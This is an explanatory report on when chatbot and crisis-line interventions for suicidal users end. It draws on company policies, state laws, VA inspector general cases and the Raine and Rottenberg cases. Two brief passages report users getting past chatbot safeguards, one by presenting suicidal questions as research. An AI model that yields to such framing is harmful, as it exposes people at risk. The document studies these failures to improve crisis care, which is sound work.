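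## What deployed chatbots do after they detect a crisis

Companies publish a fair amount about how their chatbots detect suicidal users and what happens first, but much less about when that special handling ends. In their public descriptions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give no ending condition that depends on whether the person has become safer. When a measure does end, it is usually because a timer runs out, someone presses a button, or the conversation ends.

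In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared six AI companies' public policies as of February 2026 for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's offices. All but DeepSeek had some public policy on suicide and self-harm, and most pointed users to crisis services. The companies differed mainly in whether the chatbot kept talking. ChatGPT offered empathy and grounding exercises, which direct attention to the person's surroundings. The comparison lists Google's Gemini as redirecting people to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. xAI's Grok shared crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently, and Meta left much of the choice to developers who build on its Llama models.

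Saltz and Leibowicz argue that when a chatbot cuts off someone in crisis, the abandonment may harm them. A chatbot that shows a hotline number and then stops talking has ended the intervention based only on a referral.

They also knew of no company that reported suicidal users to the police or connected them directly with human support. Since February, OpenAI has begun alerting contacts whom adult users chose in advance, and Google has changed how Gemini responds, so parts of the comparison are out of date.

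### Long conversations and new ones

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) puts this at more than a million people a week. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could change the figure considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch most real cases. The figure leaves out people who give only implicit signs. It might also leave out the algebra student, because she disclosed suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent.

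In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it found applied safety guidelines more consistently. In the statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company explains what triggers the switch but doesn't say when a conversation returns to the original model.

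OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. In a case like that, the intervention ends even though no person or system has judged that the danger has passed.

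By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Its published comparison covers users asking for self-harm instructions. A model could refuse every such request without ever asking again how safe the person is.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported a similar gap between short and long exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The two tests may differ in difficulty, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The company also had its models take over real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. This suggests that a model can recover from a poor start, so a chatbot that dropped the subject too early may still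 be able to return to it.

Until recently, a chatbot might have had no record in a new chat that the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts in an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user discloses suicidal intent on Monday and makes an ambiguous request in a new chat on Tuesday, the note can help ChatGPT interpret the request.

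In OpenAI's tests on difficult suicide and self-harm cases, its updates to ChatGPT improved safe responses by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell from these percentages how often the chatbot still fails. The summaries ChatGPT uses in later conversations scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Although 4.34 is a good score, an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in those conversations.

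OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" and consulted mental health experts about how long the model should consider earlier context. It doesn't publish the limit or say whether the user can do anything to end the extra caution sooner. In the Beijing study, most of the young callers who attempted suicide after their call first did so within a month. A summary that lasted a day would miss most of that period. But those callers were at very high risk, so a month may be longer than most ChatGPT users need.

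OpenAI says the summaries help ChatGPT calm a conversation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. It doesn't describe ChatGPT using them to check on the user the next day, so they are also no substitute for follow-up contact.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has chosen. Adult users can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as an extension of the feature that alerts parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress.

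When automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that may indicate a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person themselves. Trained staff then review the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

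According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the message sent to the trusted contact names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It includes no details of the chat and warns that the system may have misread the conversation or that the user may feel differently by now.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives contacts advice that resembles what crisis counsellors do. The contact should ask directly about suicide, help the person find more support, and agree on when to check in again. If they can't reach the person, they should try another way or ask someone else the person trusts. They should call emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate.

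Sending the alert does not hand over responsibility for the person's safety. In its sample message, OpenAI reasonably tells the contact that they're "not responsible for keeping them safe". The contact agreed to the role in general, perhaps months earlier, and may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI describes no step in which the contact confirms having reached the person, and no later check on how the person is. The company may therefore not know whether the contact read the alert or reached the person.

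This is a missed opportunity, because a friend's direct confirmation is the evidence the company lacks. OpenAI could add two buttons to the alert, "I've reached them and I'm with them" and "I can't reach them". Users would have to agree beforehand to let the company see the answer. Some contacts would forget to press either button, so OpenAI should keep the danger on record as unresolved when it gets no reply.

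The hour allowed for review is also long, because a severe spell of suicidal desire can last little more than an hour. An alert could arrive when the worst has nearly passed, or after the person has acted. Human review still helps prevent false alerts, which could embarrass the user and frighten someone close to them. A faster first check by a person might reduce the delay while keeping that protection.

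Many users may not know that the feature exists, though NPR's evidence comes from only a few people. The NPR reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen it mentioned in ChatGPT, and a colleague completed the sign-up for the first time without being told about it. When asked about the feature, the voice assistant first suggested that the user might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that in text ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

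Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that offering Trusted Contact to everyone before an emergency would be ideal. People in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden. The feature may therefore work best for people who already have someone they can talk to.

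### Crisis banners and hotline buttons

Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model, to scan active conversations with Claude for possible suicide or self-harm risk. It also flags fiction centred on these subjects. A banner then offers helplines and a link to a five-minute safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and it won't reappear for about two hours after they have seen it.

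The two-hour limit is a reasonable way to avoid pestering people, but it doesn't depend on whether they are safe. A new crisis could begin and end before the banner can reappear, though Claude can still respond to it in its own words. A better rule would show the banner again within two hours if someone says something clearly more serious, such as that they intend to act tonight, but not if they only repeat an earlier remark.

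The safety plan tool is anonymous, and Anthropic doesn't share conversations with Koko or the helplines. This protects the user's privacy, but Claude probably won't know whether the user made a plan or called anyone unless the user mentions it. Working on a plan with someone may help more than just having one, so Claude could ask what the user put in it and whether any part would be hard to carry out at night.

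Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm has a section on "continuing support", which says the company designed Claude to remain supportive and encourage people to connect with others. It does not specify when that support should end.

Claude can end a chat as a last resort, for example when a user persists with abuse after repeated attempts to redirect them, but Anthropic directs it not to do so when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. "Might be" sets a suitably low threshold, because Claude doesn't need to be sure of the danger to keep the conversation open. But Claude could obey this rule and still end the intervention too early, by going back to the algebra and never mentioning the student's safety again.

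Google's current approach differs from the one listed in the February comparison. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel that lets Gemini users call, text or chat with a crisis line. Once activated, the option stays available for the rest of the conversation, so Google evidently expects the conversation to continue. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* bar instructions for suicide and self-harm but don't require Gemini to stop talking to someone who mentions them.

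Keeping the hotline visible seems better suited to a long conversation than showing it once, since the person can use it whenever they're ready and the chatbot doesn't have to keep repeating the number. But Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* reports that users can dismiss the panel. They might do so because they feel better, have saved the number, or don't want help, so dismissing it is no better evidence of safety than saying "I'm fine now". Google doesn't say whether the option returns in a new chat.

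The table compares when each measure ends and how the company might learn what happened next.

| Measure | What ends it | How the company might learn whether the person is safe |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safety summaries | An unpublished time limit | From what the user writes later |
| Trusted Contact alert | Staff decide against an alert, or send one | From what the user writes later; no report from the contact is described |
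| Claude's crisis banner | The user dismisses it; it stays away for about two hours | From what the user writes later |
| Gemini's hotline panel | The user dismisses it, or the conversation ends | From what the user writes later |

### What state laws require

California and New York now require operators of companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users, but neither state says when that response should end or requires companies to measure how users fare afterwards.

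California's SB 243 requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting on 1 July 2027. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the report must include how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and its protocols for keeping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* limits the report to the listed items, so a company that had measured whether users were safer the next day could not include the result, though it could publish it elsewhere.

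Referrals are easy to count, but the total is hard to interpret because each notification counts the same whether the user called the number or closed the app. A chatbot that shows a hotline number whenever a user quotes a sad song lyric could report more referrals than one that helps many people in real danger. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in July 2025, would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular independent audits. That would have given the state a better idea of how many users were at risk, but not of what happened to them.

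SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". A company could take this as a reason to ask about suicidal thoughts again before leaving the subject, as crisis counsellors do, but the law doesn't specify when or how often to take these measurements.

New York prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for "detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, the protocol must include a referral to crisis services but is "not limited to" that. "Addressing" might therefore mean more than giving a referral, but the law does not specify.

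New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). This is the only repeated duty in the two New York sections. The reminder goes to all users, whether or not they have mentioned suicide, and the operator learns nothing from it about their safety.

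Lawmakers have good reason not to set an end point, since no study has established one. They could still ask companies for more useful records, such as how often a chatbot asked a direct question about safety before leaving the subject, and how often a person or service confirmed taking over. Companies could report both figures without publishing anyone's conversation.

### What people in crisis used AI for

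*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 mental health experts. The researchers recruited the 53 adults in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America. Each person described their most memorable experience in chronological order, including why they had chosen AI, what they hoped for, what they did afterwards and whether they would use it again.

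People used AI to fill gaps between other kinds of support. Some couldn't get professional help, and others feared stigma or burdening people they knew. Ajmani and colleagues see turning to a chatbot as help-seeking, and therefore as a sign that the person may be willing to take a positive step. The experts emphasised that connecting with another human being is an essential step in a crisis.

The study's accounts are useful for understanding why people choose AI, but they can't show how often a conversation with it leads to such a step. The respondents had survived their crisis, were in touch with a mental health organisation and had chosen to describe one memorable conversation. Most were under 36, and nobody under 18 took part. "Crisis" also included overwhelming distress without suicidal thoughts.

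Ajmani and colleagues propose that a responsible AI intervention should make the user more prepared to take a positive action and less drawn to any harmful action they intend. They draw on the *stages of change model*, in which people move through stages of readiness before they change their behavior. Someone who isn't ready to phone a crisis line might be ready to text a friend, and a chatbot that helps write that text does more for them than one that repeats the crisis line's number.

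This is a good aim for a conversation but a weak stopping rule. As in the Dutch self-test trial, people may say they are more likely to seek help without becoming more likely to do it. A user who says "I'll tell my sister tomorrow" is more prepared, but may still be in danger tonight. The second part of the proposal, whether the person is moving away from harming themselves, matters more for deciding when to stop.

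The chatbot can also make the first part easier to check by helping the user choose a step they can take now. The algebra student could wake her sister while the chat is still open. If the student comes back and says they have talked, her report is better evidence than a promise, though the chatbot still hasn't heard from the sister herself.

Some users won't want to involve anyone else. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists this among the field's unsolved problems. A chatbot that won't reply again until the user calls someone may lose its chance to help. It can instead accept the user's refusal, keep the conversation open and suggest a smaller step.

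### How long caution should last

One reason to stay cautious is that a disclosure changes the meaning of later messages. A request for a farewell poem looks different if the same person wrote about wanting to die the night before. Saltz and Leibowicz also note that people can move towards a crisis and back again within one conversation. They cite an essay by Django Ellenhorn, who got around a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by presenting his questions as research. A chatbot that judged each message on its own would be easier to mislead in this way.

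Privacy is a strong reason to limit that caution. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to identify suicidal users. Saltz and Leibowicz add that chatbots lack protections equivalent to those of American health privacy law, and that users often can't tell how long companies keep their disclosures or how companies use them.

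Caution can also discourage the disclosures that chatbots rely on to detect a crisis. Many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had often turned to AI to avoid being judged. If one disclosure leads to weeks of guarded answers, a user may say nothing the next time or switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. It's unclear how often this happens, and a company would struggle to count these users because it would see only that they had stopped mentioning suicide.

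False alarms add to the harm that lasting restrictions can do. Suppose a classifier checks a million users, and 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is the share OpenAI estimated. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. These error rates are invented, but they show that when the signs are this rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag mostly the wrong people. Any lasting restriction would then mainly affect people who had never been in danger.

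These objections apply much more to some forms of caution than to others. Refusing to give details of suicide methods barely affects a person who has recovered, so a chatbot can keep refusing indefinitely. Repeated questions and hotline messages quickly become a burden, so the chatbot should stop them unless the person gives a new sign of danger. A private note about the disclosure falls in between. It could expire after a stated period, perhaps a month, and the user should be able to see it and correct mistakes. Alerting another person without the user's agreement at the time is the most intrusive step and should require new evidence each time.

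With separate rules like these, the chatbot could stop its questions for the evening when the student said "I'm fine now" and still take her disclosure into account. It would help her with question 6 and ask once the next day how she was doing. If she said she didn't want to talk about it, the chatbot would drop the subject unless it saw a new sign of danger.

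## Investigations of cases closed too early

The best-documented case of premature closure comes from the Veterans Crisis Line, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs by phone, chat and text. Late one evening in early 2021, a veteran in their thirties texted the line. The veteran died by suicide about 11 minutes after the responder's last message. The VA Office of Inspector General's *A Patient's Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023) reconstructs the contact from phone records, interviews and screenshots from a relative. The human responder, like a chatbot, had only typed messages to work from.

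| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:14 p.m. | The patient texts the line, and at first denies any intent or specific plan |
| 10:30 | The patient writes that they had been about to attempt suicide when they decided to make contact |
| Shortly before 10:50 | The patient admits to not having been "entirely honest" and describes what was probably preparation for an attempt, or an attempt, during the conversation |
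| 11:02 | In their last message, the patient says they have texted a relative a "hint" to start the safety plan |
| 11:02 to 11:29 | The responder keeps writing, and three times asks whether the patient is still there |
| About 11:29 | The responder sends a last message and closes the contact |
| 11:40 | Time of death in the autopsy report |

The patient was in an outbuilding about 30 feet from the house, with the means of suicide within reach, and the relative was indoors. Under the safety plan, the patient would go inside, the relative would lock away anything dangerous, and the patient would go to bed and wait for a call from their own clinicians the next day. The responder recorded that the patient had stayed until the contact "ended normally", although the patient had written nothing for 27 minutes.

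### How the closure fitted the guidance

The crisis line advised responders to end a text session after 15 minutes of silence. They were supposed to prompt the person once before then, briefly explain why they were ending the session, and remind the person to get in touch again in a crisis. This responder waited almost twice as long and sent more prompts than required.

Inspectors concluded that ending the conversation was consistent with the guidance if the responder believed that the patient was not at imminent risk and that a safety plan was in place. The messages show that the responder believed both without having verified either.

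| What the responder believed | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The patient had left the outbuilding | The responder suggested leaving, but no surviving message says that the patient did |
| The relative knew what was going on | The patient mentioned a "hint", and the responder didn't ask what it said |
| The relative would secure the means | The patient said this would happen once they had told the relative, but nobody checked |
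| The patient didn't want to die | The patient wrote "I'm not going to die today", but also "Part of me doesn't want to do this anymore" |

The relative told inspectors that the patient had texted asking them to put away the kind of means involved in earlier attempts. The relative didn't know that the patient was considering another kind or had contacted the crisis line. A detective reportedly said that the relative went to look for the patient because the patient never came into the house. So the hint was real, but the patient had carried out only part of the plan, which the responder could easily have mistaken for all of it.

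A longer time limit would probably not have helped. If the autopsy time is right, the patient lived for another 23 minutes after the 15-minute limit ran out at 11:17. The responder spent the extra time sending messages through the one channel the patient had stopped answering.

Silence alone is weak evidence of danger, but this silence came before the most important steps of the plan were confirmed. A chatbot could keep a list of such steps during a conversation, which would help it distinguish between silences that a timer treats alike. For example, it has less reason to worry if the user goes quiet after writing "I'm inside and my brother is with me" than after "I'll go in soon".

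### The missed checks

The most serious omission came just before 10:50, when the patient described what they had probably just done. Under the line's guidance, the responder should have explored whether the patient needed medical attention and what they now intended to do. Instead, the responder suggested distractions, such as talking to the relative.

The patient had also written about wanting to get drunk enough to go through with it. The responder didn't ask whether the patient was drinking, and later told inspectors that the patient hadn't mentioned alcohol. The line had no written guidance on this yet, but the VA Office of Inspector General would still have expected the responder to ask. The relative said the patient had been drinking beer, though not much.

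Inspectors also criticised the responder for suggesting only once that the patient move away from the means, and for not switching to a phone call when the replies stopped.

The easiest check was to contact the relative, and the patient had twice offered to let the responder do so. Asked about phoning the relative before closing, the responder said, "I can't say that I considered it." The text system couldn't start a conversation with a new number, but the line allowed a second responder to phone while the first kept texting. A call would have let the responders tell the relative where the patient was and which means to remove, and find out whether the plan was under way.

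One expert gave inspectors another crisis line's written rule for conversations that end abruptly. Staff there must phone the person if the conversation covered suicide but, in the staff member's opinion, reached neither a safety plan nor a final resolution. This rule is stricter than a silence timer, but like any rule that depends on the helper's own opinion, it can fail when the helper is wrong. It might have failed here too, because this responder thought there was a safety plan.

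The inspectors' conclusion contains a better stopping rule, based on a verified condition. Given the patient's risk and the unanswered messages, they would have expected the responder to keep the contact open until the relative or another third party confirmed that the patient was safe. This rule would be impractical to apply to everyone who mentions suicide, since many people have nobody nearby or don't want anyone told, but it is reasonable for someone at imminent risk who has named a person in the next building and offered to put the responder in touch with them.

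### A record that hid the mistake

The responder's notes made the contact look much safer than it was. The responder wrote that the patient had not put any plans into action and that a family member had been given the means, but later explained that the second entry described what the plan "would be". The responder also recorded the patient's answer to a routine closing question, but a reviewer found that the responder had never asked it.

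After the death, a supervisor checked these notes and found that they met the line's standards. The supervisor couldn't compare them with the conversation itself, because the line had offered a text service since 2011 without keeping the conversations. Managers began a full investigation almost 11 months later. VA says the line made this decision independently, while the Inspector General says its own inspection prompted it. The inspectors had found the case by chance while reading the patient's records for a different inspection.

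The responder's regular job was to monitor the quality of other people's crisis conversations. The responder also handled contacts as overtime, and nobody had monitored those for about three years. Being trained to recognise a bad closure in someone else's work evidently didn't stop the responder from making one.

An AI agent that writes its own case notes could make the same mistake on a much larger scale, so a reviewer should be able to compare its notes with the full conversation.

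The follow-up didn't help either. The responder sent a routine referral to the local suicide prevention team, and a case manager phoned the patient and the relative the next day. That would have been soon enough for most callers, but this patient had died the night before. The team learned of the death on the fourth day, after asking the sheriff's department to check on the patient. Follow-up contact can address doubt about the coming days, but it can't replace a check that is needed within minutes.

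The follow-up then went on too long. The crisis line knew about the death by the ninth day, but caring letters addressed to the patient kept arriving until about day 80. Hospital staff also phoned four times and wrote once about appointments. A friend of the family complained of harassment. An agent that schedules messages months ahead needs a reliable way to learn when it must stop.

### What changed afterwards

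VA agreed with all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations, which cover supervision, record-keeping, reviews of deaths and the treatment of bereaved families. None would change the line's 15-minute rule or require confirmation before a responder closes a high-risk contact. The inspectors had identified the missing check, but their recommendations mainly make it easier to notice afterwards that a responder has skipped it.

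The line made some changes before the report. In April 2021, it added guidance on asking about access to alcohol and drugs. In March 2022, it stopped using other staff as responders on overtime, and in May 2022, responders began copying text conversations into the case record.

In *Statement of Julie Kroviak, MD*, Kroviak (2024), a senior official in the Inspector General's office, told a U.S. congressional subcommittee that the recommendations on monitoring overtime staff and stopping the letters had been completed, but one about managers' conduct was still open. Before the interviews, a director had advised the responder to answer only the questions asked and not to volunteer anything. Kroviak also warned against dismissing such findings as one-offs. Two earlier inspections had found that responders failed to deal properly with one caller's heavy drinking and another's access to a weapon.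 At a congressional hearing in June 2025, the committee chairman said that, as he understood it, the line had still not completed an internal investigation of how staff and leaders had acted.

*Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the service more broadly. The line's quality monitors rate samples of calls, chats and texts against 48 standards. For five of these standards, the table shows how often the monitors rated a responder unsuccessful.

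| Standard | Fiscal year 2023 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal plan and intent | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Third-party interaction | 16.4% | 15.6% |
| Safety plan | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Counselling about access to means | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Ending the interaction appropriately | 2.4% | 3.3% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because each standard applies to a different set of conversations, but monitors faulted responders far more often for how they handled plans and intent than for how they ended conversations. A responder can close a conversation properly without knowing how much danger remains. A company that audits only its chatbot's closing messages could therefore record excellent scores while missing most of the problem.

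GAO also worried that text and chat responders had to handle two conversations at once. It reported that by January 2026, responders could tell a supervisor that they couldn't take a second conversation because the first needed their full attention. This option may improve the service, but it would not have changed the 2021 case, because that responder had only one conversation.

The line still has to decide what to tell families about serious mistakes. In July 2024 it withdrew its procedure for disclosing them because it had concluded that the underlying policy didn't apply to a non-clinical service. GAO's recommendation to create a new procedure was still open in early 2026. Without disclosure, a family may never learn that they have a reason to request the transcript.

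### Removing a high-risk flag

VA also closes some interventions over months. When staff judge that a patient is at high risk of suicide, they flag the patient's medical record, and clinicians must follow the patient closely until the flag is removed.

The patient who texted in 2021 had received a flag in late 2019, after reporting suicidal behaviour from about two months earlier. In early 2020, a psychiatrist rated their immediate risk as moderate to low and a committee removed the flag. That autumn the patient reported no suicidal thoughts in the previous three months, and they and their psychologist agreed to end therapy. A week before the death, the patient again denied suicidal thoughts, and the psychiatrist planned to see them in eight weeks.

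Each of these decisions looks reasonable by itself, but together they left the patient with much less support. However, the patient died about a year after the flag was removed, and the inspectors didn't list the removal among the failures. It would be unfair to call the removal premature closure just because the patient later died.

An earlier case in San Diego gives better grounds for criticism. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide* (2019) rejects an allegation that staff failed to provide care when the patient sought it. Inspectors also judged the patient's suicide risk assessment adequate. But a suicide prevention coordinator had removed the patient's flag, which marked them for extra care, without contacting them. According to Audacy, this happened in spring 2018, and the report found that VA "does not have clear"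 requirements for removing flags.

In another case inspected by the VA Office of Inspector General, the patient returned the coordinator's voicemail in late 2018, said they were "doing fine" and mentioned a private therapist. The coordinator removed the flag and wrote that the patient no longer met the criteria. In early 2019, the patient phoned the Veterans Crisis Line and denied being suicidal at that moment, but described recent suicidal thoughts with a plan and the means to carry it out. The patient may have been fine when they said so, but the coordinator had accepted "I'm fine" and "I have a therapist", the two kinds of reassurance a chatbot is most likely to hear.

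After the San Diego case, the Inspector General recommended a national policy on how to remove flags, and in July 2020 closed that recommendation as implemented. VA's November 2020 suicide prevention guide has a committee from several disciplines advise the coordinator on removals. A committee can catch one person's oversight, but if all its members rely on the same denial, it has little more evidence than the coordinator alone. In its inspection of the Marion health care system, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) again raised concerns about how staff had managed the flag of a patient who died by suicide.

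These inspections each follow one patient, so they can't show how many patients die after losing a flag, or whether keeping it would have saved them. Comparing flagged patients with those whose flags staff have removed wouldn't show whether keeping a flag saves lives either, because staff should be keeping the flags of the patients they worry about most.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of closing a case is letting a stored note about a suicidal disclosure expire. The San Diego case suggests that, before the note expires, the chatbot could ask the user once how things have been and keep the note a little longer if the answer is worrying.

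### Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine

Much less is established about deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. The two cases here are known mainly from a mother's essay and a lawsuit, and neither is an independent reconstruction like the one inspectors made of the 2021 text contact.

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died in early 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later found months of conversations in which Sophie had used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry. In a New York Times essay in August 2025, Reiley writes that Sophie told the chatbot she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. It urged her to reach out to someone and suggested ways of coping. Sophie also told it that she was seeing a therapist but hadn't told anyone about her suicidal thoughts.

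On this account, the chatbot recognised the danger and gave sensible advice. But Sophie had told it that her therapist didn't know, so neither its advice nor the therapist's involvement amounted to a handover. It also had a date, which gave it an obvious time to ask again. Sophie told her parents that she was suicidal about two months before she died. Reiley argues that the chatbot made it easier for her daughter to hide how bad things were, though she doesn't claim that it killed her. She asks whether such a system should have to alert someone. OpenAI responded that it was developing better tools to detect and respond to distress.

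Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint makes grave allegations about what ChatGPT wrote to him. The allegation most relevant to closure is that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court response of November 2025, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had bypassed its safeguards, violating the terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

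The two counts can both be right, in which case the system detected possible danger hundreds of times and responded with a referral at least 100 times. OpenAI offers the referrals as evidence that the safeguards worked, and they do show that ChatGPT didn't simply ignore the risk. But long before the hundredth referral, a running count would have been good reason to doubt that the earlier ones had led to a handover.

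Neither case establishes that ChatGPT judged the danger to be over. The Veterans Crisis Line responder held a mistaken belief about the patient's safety and needed to check it. A chatbot may hold no such belief, and may answer each alarming message with a suitable referral without tracking whether the last one led to anything. That leaves the person in the same position as the patient, but a chatbot of this kind first needs a record that the danger is still unresolved.

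### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

In the 2021 contact, the responder satisfied a silence rule while the person was still in acute danger. This one well-documented case shows that the rule can fail and which unconfirmed beliefs made the failure possible. A designer can use both findings without knowing how common such cases are.

Case reports can't be used to estimate how often people come to harm after a case is closed. Suppose a service closes 1,000 conversations under the same rule because the person has stopped replying, and one of those people dies. Investigators may describe that conversation minute by minute, but they will probably never look at the other 999. Some of those people had gone to bed, and others may have been in just as much danger and survived.

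The Veterans Crisis Line's own figures don't show how often it closes cases too early. GAO examined a list of 316 suicides reported to the line between October 2022 and March 2024. The line had classed eight deaths by suicide in that period as critical incidents, meaning that its own actions or failures had created a significant risk of serious harm. Eight is about 2.5% of 316, but the line hears about only some deaths and decides for itself which ones count as critical incidents. A misleading record can also make a badly handled contact look like a good one, as the 2021 case shows.

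Hindsight makes the warning signs in a transcript stand out. A reader who knows about the death will notice "Part of me doesn't want to do this anymore" and overlook "I'm not going to die today", while the responder had to weigh both as they arrived. Even the most alarming message was ambiguous. Two of the three outside experts thought it described an attempt or preparation during the conversation, but the third said, "I don't know, and nobody knows really."

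The transcript may also be incomplete. The relative's screenshots contain 80 messages from the patient, while the phone records show 90. Deleted messages or different ways of counting could explain the gap. The responder maintained that the patient had confirmed being outside the outbuilding, and the inspectors couldn't rule out that a missing message contained this confirmation. They still considered the surviving messages coherent enough for a thorough review.

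Hindsight can't explain all of the criticism, though. The line's managers already knew about the death when they first reviewed the contact, and one was confident that the veteran "couldn't have received better". Their assessment changed after they read the messages. Reviewers then looked at seven of the responder's other contacts and found similar weaknesses, including poor endings and a failure to involve other people. The reviewers also knew about the death, which may have made them stricter, and seven contacts is a small sample.

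The ambiguity of the key message was also a reason to ask about it. The responder could have sent one more question, or accepted the offer to speak to the relative, without foreseeing the death. It is uncertain whether either step would have saved the patient. The relative said they could have intervened differently if they had known about the other means, and the inspectors concluded that leaving the relative out contributed to the death. But the inspectors could not test this, and their findings don't establish legal liability.

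A service could learn more by reviewing a random sample of closed conversations, including those that seem to have gone well. The reviewers shouldn't know what happened to each person afterwards. For each conversation, they would record which facts about the person's safety the helper relied on and whether anyone had confirmed each one. This would show how often the service closes cases based on unconfirmed facts, though measuring how often people come to harm would still require follow-up. An AI company that keeps its transcripts could begin such a review without waiting for a death, if its users have agreed to let people read them.
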